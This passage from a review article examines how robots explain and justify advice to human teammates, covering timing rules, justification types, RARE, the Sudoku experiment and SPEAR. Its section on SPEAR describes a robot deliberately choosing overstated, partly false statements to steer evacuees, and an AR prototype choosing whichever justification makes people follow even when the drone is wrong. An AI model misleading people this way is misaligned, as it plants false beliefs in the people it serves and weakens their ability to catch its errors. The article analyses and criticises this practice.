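MARS was also limited to small searches with one person. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Explainable Decision Support for Human-Robot Teams* (Tabrez, Luebbers and colleagues, 2024) proposed a version that groups squares into regions. It can choose among 100 regions and then among the roughly 100 squares inside one, instead of among 10,000 squares at once. In simulations over areas of up to 77 acres, this version found a higher average share of targets than the alternatives, but the simulations do not show how real people would respond to its guidance.

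### Deciding when to explain

The arrows sometimes reversed after a new sensor reading, particularly when a person stood between two suspected mines. This frustrated participants, one of whom complained that with only arrows "you couldn't see why the system was changing its mind". Hayes's group responded with *justifications*, in which a robot explains why its recommendation is right when it differs from what the person expected.

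A robot that justified everything would keep interrupting people, and they might learn to ignore it. Luebbers and colleagues therefore designed a rule that weighs the value of a justification against the cost of interrupting. The rule combines *D*, the gap between the rewards that the robot and the person expect, with *T*, the gap between their expected paths. The formula for *T* is:

T = Σ g^(distance from the person)

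The sum covers every square on only one of the two paths. Since *g* is between 0 and 1, differences closer to the person count for more. If *g* were 0.8, a square next to the person would add 0.8 to *T*, while one ten squares away would add only 0.11.

The value of speaking is the largest of three quantities:

V = max(aD, bT, cD + kT)

Designers tune the weights *a*, *b*, *c* and *k*, as well as the cost, for each task. The robot speaks if the value exceeds the cost. Suppose a = 0.5, b = 2, c = 0.3, k = 1 and the cost is 8:

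| D | T | aD | bT | cD + kT | Largest | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 10 | 6 | 9 | 10 | Speak |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | Stay silent |
| 15 | 3.9 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 8.4 | 8.4 | Speak |

In the last case, the two mismatches are large enough to justify an interruption only when combined, which is why the rule includes a combined term.

The rule uses the robot's last recommendation as a proxy for the person's own plan, so it can cause pointless interruptions. With the same weights, D = 20 and T = 0 would give a value of 10, and the robot would interrupt the person to justify a route they already planned to take.

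To test the timing, Luebbers and colleagues showed ten graduate students in robotics and human-computer interaction three videos of a treasure hunt, each 21 turns long. The videos paused at points where the drones could offer a justification, and the students rated how useful one would be on a five-point scale. The average was 2.34 when the drones justified their advice every turn, 2.74 when they did every four turns, and 4.16 when they followed the rule. The rule and the four-turn schedule each produced five justifications, so the rule's advantage over that schedule did not come from speaking less often.

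*Explainable Guidance and Justification for Mental Model Alignment in Human-Robot Teams* (Luebbers and Hayes, 2024) describes the rule's timing as significantly more useful, but the original paper gives only averages and standard deviations, with no significance test. The students also watched rather than played, and they rated only the moments when each schedule offered a justification, so their ratings cannot show whether the rule failed to offer one when it should have.

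### What a justification should contain

Luebbers and colleagues next compared different kinds of justification. They recruited 104 people online to play the treasure hunt and analyzed data from 91. In each of two rounds, players had 60 turns to find as many of the 25 treasures buried in a maze as they could, while drones searched overhead and recommended a path. One group received no justifications, and each of the other four received one kind, at moments chosen by the timing rule.

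*Policy-based* justifications compared the results of following the old and new paths. The global version gave the total number of treasures the player could expect to find, and the local version gave the number of moves needed to find one. *Environment-based* justifications showed how the probabilities had changed. The global version alternated between the old and new heatmaps of the whole maze, while the local version showed only the probabilities at the old and new destinations.

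| Average result | Global policy | Local policy | Global environment | Local environment | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves that matched the recommendation | 84.7% | 81.5% | 70.7% | 75.5% | 70.5% |
| Treasures found | 9.28 | 8.47 | 7.00 | 7.78 | 6.32 |
| Time per move | 1.30 s | 1.40 s | 2.01 s | 2.10 s | 1.90 s |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 4.15 | 3.94 | 5.23 | 4.80 | 4.87 |
| How understandable and useful the justifications were (1 to 7) | 4.32 | 4.24 | 5.40 | 4.96 | n/a |

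When Luebbers and colleagues pooled the global and local versions, players who saw policy-based justifications followed more recommendations, found more treasures and moved faster than players who saw environment-based justifications or none. All of these differences were significant. Environment-based justifications did not significantly improve any of the three measures compared with no justifications.

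The evidence is weaker that the justifications persuaded people when they appeared. On turns when the rule called for a justification, players followed 56% of recommendations with policy-based justifications, 49% with none and 45% with environment-based ones. Only the difference between policy-based and environment-based justifications was significant. Policy-based justifications may have made people more willing to follow the drones in general, without doing much to persuade them when the advice changed.

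Players were also more likely to follow the drones they trusted less. They rated drones that gave environment-based justifications as significantly more trustworthy and intelligent than drones that gave policy-based ones, and found the environment-based justifications easier to understand. But they trusted drones that gave no justification almost as much as those that gave environment-based ones, so the study does not show that explaining a recommendation increases trust. Workload did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

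Following the drones helped players in this game because the advice was good. The share of recommendations a player followed correlated strongly with the number of treasures they found (r = 0.77). Luebbers and colleagues acknowledge that policy-based justifications give people little opportunity to question the robot, and that players would probably have done much worse if the advice had been poor. They recommend policy-based justifications when the robot is likely to be more competent than the person, and environment-based ones when the person has expertise that the robot lacks.

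This advice is sensible, but the experiment tested only good recommendations, so it doesn't show that environment-based justifications help people catch bad ones. The group also designed an augmented reality prototype that chooses between the two kinds of justification according to the drone's confidence. If the drone were confident but wrong, the prototype would choose the kind that makes people more likely to follow its recommendation.

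### When explanations get in the way

Explanations can also slow people down. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2021) reports a study of this in which a person and a software-controlled teammate built a house together in the video game Minecraft. The teammate chose its actions with decision trees, which are branching series of questions about the situation. The display showed no explanation, a short phrase stating what the teammate had decided, or the full decision tree.

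In the first experiment, 48 people watched the game and answered questions whenever it paused. Both explanations helped them understand how the teammate made decisions, but only the tree significantly improved their predictions of what it would do. Neither improved their awareness of what was happening, probably because they could already see the teammate's screen.

In the second experiment, 30 people with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience built the house with the teammate, once with each display. Paleja and colleagues had also timed everyone building alone and, because the times fell into two clusters, called the 13 slower builders novices and the 17 faster ones experts. Novices finished significantly faster with the short phrases than with either no explanation or the tree. Experts took significantly longer with explanations than without them. They were also slower when the display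 included the teammate's guess about what they were doing as well as its own policy.

Paleja and colleagues suggest that the experts already had a good idea of what the teammate would do, so reading the explanations hurt them more than it helped. However, the researchers did not measure understanding during the second experiment, and they divided people into novices and experts only after seeing the data. The finding should be tested again with groups defined in advance.

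Participants also rated the teammate as more intelligent when it showed the decision tree than when it showed nothing, even though the tree did not speed up either group. In the treasure hunt, players likewise preferred environment-based justifications but did better with policy-based ones. Designers who choose explanations by asking people which ones they like may therefore choose ones that don't help people work.

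The Minecraft explanations stayed on screen throughout the game, whereas Hayes's group designed its rule to avoid constant explanation. The experts' slowdown is therefore not evidence against well-timed justifications, but it does suggest that the penalty for interrupting should depend on the person as well as the task. In the example where D = 20 and T = 3, the value of speaking was 10. If the penalty were 8 for a novice and 12 for an expert, the robot should explain itself only to the novice.

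## How a robot corrects a teammate's misunderstanding

Besides justifying its recommendations, a robot can try to correct the mistaken belief behind a teammate's choices, so that the person needs fewer recommendations. To do this, it has to work out which misunderstanding matters most and put the correction into words.

### Finding the fact that matters most

RARE, which estimates what a teammate doesn't know about the rewards in a task, also includes a repair step that Tabrez and colleagues designed for mistakes that end in failure. The robot simulates what the person would do with their current beliefs and adds up the rewards they would really receive until the task ends. It repeats the simulation for each missing fact, assuming the person knows that fact too, and picks the one that raises the total the most. Finally, it tells the person which action will lead to failure, where they will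 fail and why.

Suppose the evacuee in the burning building doesn't know about the fire at the usual exit or a first aid kit in a side room. With their current beliefs, they walk into the fire and score −100. If they knew only about the kit, they would pick it up, still walk into the fire, and score −95. If they knew about the fire, they would take the back staircase to the street and score 90. The robot should therefore tell them about the fire.

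The published pseudocode mistakenly never records the best total found so far, so it keeps the last fact that helped at all rather than the one that helped most. If the robot tested the fire first and the kit second, it would tell the evacuee about the kit, even if knowing about the fire would help more. The accompanying text makes the intention clear, and the error is easily fixed by recording each new best total.

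Testing one fact at a time keeps messages short, but it misses cases where a teammate needs to know two facts together. If the usual exit and the back staircase were both on fire, an evacuee who learned about only one fire would head into the other. They would need to know about both to choose a safe third exit.

The robot treats speaking as one of its possible actions, and speaks when it expects that to bring more reward than continuing the task. This calculation assumes that people accept the facts they hear, but in practice they did not always do so.

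### The Sudoku experiment

In 2019, Tabrez and colleagues had 26 people from a university play a color-based version of Sudoku with Sawyer, an industrial robot arm. The person and the robot filled a six-by-six grid with colored blocks at the same time, each working from their own edge toward the middle. No color could appear twice in a row or touch itself, even diagonally. A block that looked fine could therefore make the puzzle impossible to finish several moves later. The robot had worked out every solution in advance.

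Participants did a multiplication problem between choosing a block and placing it, which gave the robot time to interrupt. For ten participants, the robot warned only that the block would make them fail. For another ten, it also explained which rule they would end up breaking. The remaining six made no mistakes, so they heard no warnings. If a participant placed a block despite a warning, the robot stopped the game.

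Eight of the ten games with warnings alone ended in failure, compared with two of the ten games with reasons. Tabrez and colleagues had expected warnings without reasons to make games longer, but they had not anticipated this difference in failures and did not test it for significance. A two-sided Fisher's exact test, calculated here from their counts, gives p ≈ 0.023. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the result needs repeating because the comparison was unplanned and the groups were small.

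*An Explainable Reinforcement Learning Approach for Enabling Robots to Coach Humans*, by Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes, later described the result as only 20% of people listening to the robot when it gave no reasons. This overstates the result, because a participant could follow several warnings and still fail the game by ignoring one.

Participants rated the robot as significantly more helpful when it gave reasons than when it gave only warnings or never interrupted. They also rated it as significantly more intelligent when it gave reasons than when it never interrupted, but the difference in intelligence ratings between giving reasons and giving only warnings was not significant (p = 0.225). Ratings of how sociable the robot was did not differ significantly (p = 0.1).

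Tabrez and colleagues conclude that people found the robot more trustworthy when it gave reasons, but they base this on written comments rather than a trust scale. Several people who heard only warnings wrote that they didn't believe the robot because it gave no explanation. Of the two people who failed despite hearing reasons, one said they were too absorbed in the game to take in what the robot said, and the other said they had started to treat it as a competitor.

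The experiment supports giving reasons more strongly than it supports RARE's method of choosing them. Participants had learned both rules and solved practice puzzles before the game, so most of their mistakes probably came from not looking far enough ahead. One participant wrote that the robot's help had taught them to think about later moves. The experiment also had no group that heard reasons chosen by another method.

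### Finding words that work

The Sudoku robot could name the rule a player was about to break, but a robot in a burning building has to describe places and may have no phrase that exactly matches the dangerous ones. Tabrez, Leonard and Hayes (2025) address this problem in *Single-shot policy explanation to improve task performance via semantic reward coaching* with Single-shot Policy Elicitation for Augmenting Rewards (SPEAR), which extends Hayes and Shah's exact method for describing states to also accept approximate descriptions.

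The robot again simulates where the person's beliefs would lead them. Whenever the total reward falls below a threshold set by the designer, it adds the place responsible to a list of dangers. It then chooses from its predicates the set of phrases with the lowest score:

score = cost of the phrases + L × overlap with the good route

The phrases the robot chooses must together cover every danger on the list. The robot can favor shorter phrases, and it also tries to minimize overlap, which is the number of places on the good route that the phrases would wrongly rule out. Overlap is weighted by a large number, L, so the robot accepts it only when it can't be avoided.

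Suppose two spots in the central hallway are on fire, one by the kitchen door and one by the elevator door, and the good route goes around the hallway. If each word costs 1 and L is 1,000, the robot might compare these options:

| What the robot could describe as on fire | Cost | Fires covered | Overlap with the good route | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the kitchen door" | 3 | 1 of 2 | 0 | Not allowed |
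| "the kitchen door" and "the elevator door" | 6 | 2 of 2 | 0 | 6 |
| "the central hallway" | 3 | 2 of 2 | 0 | 3 |
| "this floor" | 2 | 2 of 2 | 8 | 8,002 |

The robot announces, "The central hallway is on fire." This is an overstatement, because most of the hallway is clear. But the evacuee avoids the hallway and takes the good route, just as they would if they knew exactly where the fires were.

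When every suitable phrase rules out part of the good route, the robot marks those places as bad in its own simulation and looks for another good route that avoids them. It repeats this until it finds a route that a suitable phrase leaves open or it runs out of options. The evacuee may walk further than necessary because the robot lacked a better phrase.

Tabrez and colleagues report that SPEAR could choose from nearly 10,000 predicates within 50 seconds. The exact method from 2017 took about 60 to 120 seconds with ten predicates on similar hardware. The comparison may overstate SPEAR's advantage, because its predicates can include combinations such as "in the central hallway and near smoke", and 13 basic predicates already give 8,191 combinations. Still, SPEAR's computing time grew roughly linearly with the number of predicates, whereas the exact method's time grows exponentially. The linear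 growth was observed in simulations and isn't guaranteed, since no known method solves the underlying problem quickly in every case. The size of the building became a greater obstacle than the number of predicates.

In simulated evacuations, the messages substantially increased people's rewards. But the simulated people understood every phrase and changed their plans accordingly, so the results show that the search for phrases works but don't show whether real evacuees would do the same.

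### Testing the messages on people

In the group's first user study, 12 graduate researchers in AI and robotics ranked three kinds of message: raw coordinates, phrases that matched the important states exactly, and looser phrases. For a robot clearing a table, the exact message warned against throwing away the red cereal and the purple cereal, while the looser one warned against throwing away cereals.

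Participants generally preferred the looser messages, and nine of the 12 said they would choose them for further tasks. In the two simplest tasks, however, they ranked the raw coordinates above the exact phrases on at least some measures. Participants ranked the messages after seeing the correct behavior, so the study measured their preferences rather than whether the messages helped them.

In the second study, 38 people recruited online chose what to do in five tasks, then received a message and chose again. Half received descriptive guidance in the style of SPEAR, such as a warning about cells of a certain color. The other half received prescriptive guidance, which was a step-by-step plan.

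| Average result | Descriptive | Prescriptive | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 5.83 | 4.66 | Yes (p = 0.009) |
| Tasks with accurate knowledge (out of 5) | 4.11 | 1.82 | Yes (p < 0.0001) |
| Tasks with the correct choice (out of 5) | 4.31 | 4.74 | No (p = 0.157) |
| Mental load (1 to 7) | 3.56 | 2.73 | No (p = 0.076) |

The large difference in knowledge is unsurprising because the descriptive messages included task information that the plans left out. A harder test would be to change the situation afterward and check whether people with that knowledge adapted better. Without such a change, people who just followed the plan did about as well. One participant admitted following the robot's directions instead of their own first choice.

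Tabrez and colleagues also conclude from the rankings in the first study that SPEAR's explanations reduce mental load. In the second study, the average load was higher with descriptive guidance, although the difference was not significant. The safer conclusion is that descriptions increased trust and knowledge without clearly making people's choices worse, but may take more effort to use.

### Steering people with inexact statements

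In their 2020 survey, Tabrez and colleagues use "behavior manipulation" as another name for guiding people toward a better policy, which raises an ethical question. SPEAR's score raises one too, because it penalizes a phrase for describing a safe place as dangerous only if that place is on the good route. The score therefore doesn't favor the truth over a falsehood that would produce the same behavior.

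This can reasonably be defended, since people often speak loosely and exact statements can be useless to someone who lacks the background to understand them. Tabrez, Leonard and Hayes give the example of a visitor who hears that there is a fire near Conference Room 3 but doesn't know where that is. Hearing that the north half of the building is on fire would help the visitor more, even if most of that half is safe.

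But a false belief can cause harm even after it has led the evacuee to choose the right route. The evacuee might tell a firefighter that the central hallway is impassable, or give up on a colleague who is waiting in a safe part of it. If the planned route became blocked, they might not consider the hallway even if it had become the best way out. And if they later saw that most of the hallway was clear, they might stop believing the robot.

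Overstatement also weakens the usual argument for descriptive guidance, that it leaves the decision to the person. If the robot chooses its description so that only one option looks sensible, the person has less freedom than they think. An instruction like "Take the back staircase" gives less information but doesn't mislead anyone about where the fire is.

In the survey, Tabrez and colleagues argue that this kind of steering comes from the needs of the situation, not malice, and they recommend transparency. They call for robots to anticipate when they might break moral norms, try to avoid it, and explain their decisions if they do. This is a good principle, but SPEAR doesn't implement it. A robot could say "avoid the central hallway, parts of it are on fire", which is nearly as short and also true. Designers could also use the adjustable phrase costs to penalize a phrase for each safe place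 it describes as dangerous.

Neither SPEAR study measured how people react when they learn that a message was inexact. Rules about what robots may say would also not cover every way a robot can steer people. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) describes a test of whether language models can give characters particular beliefs, including false ones, just by moving people and objects between rooms. A robot that blocks a corridor can likewise mislead people without speaking.

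### When the robot is the one who is wrong

RARE and SPEAR both assume that the robot knows the true rewards, so a disagreement about the task counts as the person's mistake.

Suppose the evacuee has seen smoke on the back staircase, but the robot's sensors missed it. When the evacuee avoids the staircase, the robot might infer that they don't know about the exit at the bottom and tell them about it. If the explanation is convincing, the evacuee could walk into the smoke, so a robot's errors become more dangerous as it gets better at changing people's minds.

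The user studies of RARE and SPEAR did not test how people respond to wrong corrections, because the robot's corrections were right. People who ignored Sawyer's unexplained warnings lost the game, but the same skepticism would protect them from an unreliable robot. One participant who heard reasons said it was easy to trust the robot even about a move that had seemed right. Reasons could help people catch a robot's mistakes by giving them something to check, or they could make those mistakes more persuasive. An experiment would need to include wrong corrections to find out which effect is stronger.

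### Letting people correct the robot

One reply to this objection is to let people correct the robot too. Hayes's group had already built a tool for this in 2021. *ARC-LfD*, by Luebbers, Brooks and colleagues, describes an augmented reality system for robots that learn a skill when a person physically guides their arm through it. A headset shows the planned movement as a series of ghostly robot hands, with any that break a rule in red. The person can add rules, such as keeping the hand above a certain height, and the robot then relearns the movement and displays it again for approval.

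The group used the system to adapt three skills without new demonstrations: putting a box in a crate, carrying an object over an obstacle and pouring into a bowl that had moved. Each adaptation took about two minutes on average. The study shows that the system works, but the user was a member of the research team, so it doesn't show that other people can use it. The system lets people change how a robot moves, which is easier than changing its model of a burning building.

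Luebbers acknowledges in the 2024 thesis that people using MARS, the group's search system, could not influence where the drones searched, even if they knew that an area was not worth searching. Luebbers proposes letting people sketch on the map to raise or lower the probabilities. Another suggestion is that a robot with low confidence could ask for help, or deliberately make its advice harder to accept without thinking. Low confidence would not reveal every error, since a robot with a faulty sensor can be confident and still wrong.

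Later researchers turned to language models, which let people make corrections in ordinary speech. In *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025), including Luebbers, drop the assumption that either teammate starts out right. They cite RARE as an example of one-way correction. They propose a user study but report no results.

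*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a working version for a wheelchair with a robot arm. If the person asks why the robot can't do something, a language model searches the robot's records for the cause. It checks whether the robot knows about the kind of object involved, whether the robot can see one, and whether something is preventing the action. The person can then disagree, for example by saying that the microwave is open, and the robot updates its record.

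Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 example conversations, running each one three times. Its explanations were correct 100% of the time when the robot had failed to see an object and 79% of the time when something was preventing an action. The second figure rose to 92% when they gave the language model a dictionary of the robot's odd names, such as an Ikea product name for a cabinet. Its suggestions for fixing the problem were correct 78% of the time. One of the researchers graded the answers, as did the language model that had produced them, and their grades largely matched. Besch and colleagues say a user study should come next.

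This system has the opposite problem from RARE. If the person insists that the microwave is open, the robot changes its record without checking whether they are right. That may suit someone who can see the microwave from their wheelchair, but it would be risky in a smoke-filled building, where either teammate could be mistaken.

In the strongest user study among this recent work, Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025) had 150 people teach a virtual robot to solve a puzzle game. A language model compared what the teachers intended with how the robot learned, then gave them feedback on the mismatch. This worked significantly better than feedback on the robot's performance or no feedback. Unlike RARE and SPEAR, the method corrects people's beliefs about the robot, but here too only the person adapts.

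When either teammate could be wrong, the team needs a way to notice disagreements and weigh the evidence for each side. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026), in *Are you with me?*, propose a method that would help teams notice disagreements by detecting four types of mismatch from their conversation. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) describes a useful method for weighing evidence, although it deals with handing over tasks, not with robots in emergencies. The method combines people's reports with automatically recorded data into one estimate of the situation and tracks the source of each piece of information. In the burning building, a robot using this method could record both its own clear sensor reading and the evacuee's report of smoke, and check the staircase before sending anyone down it.
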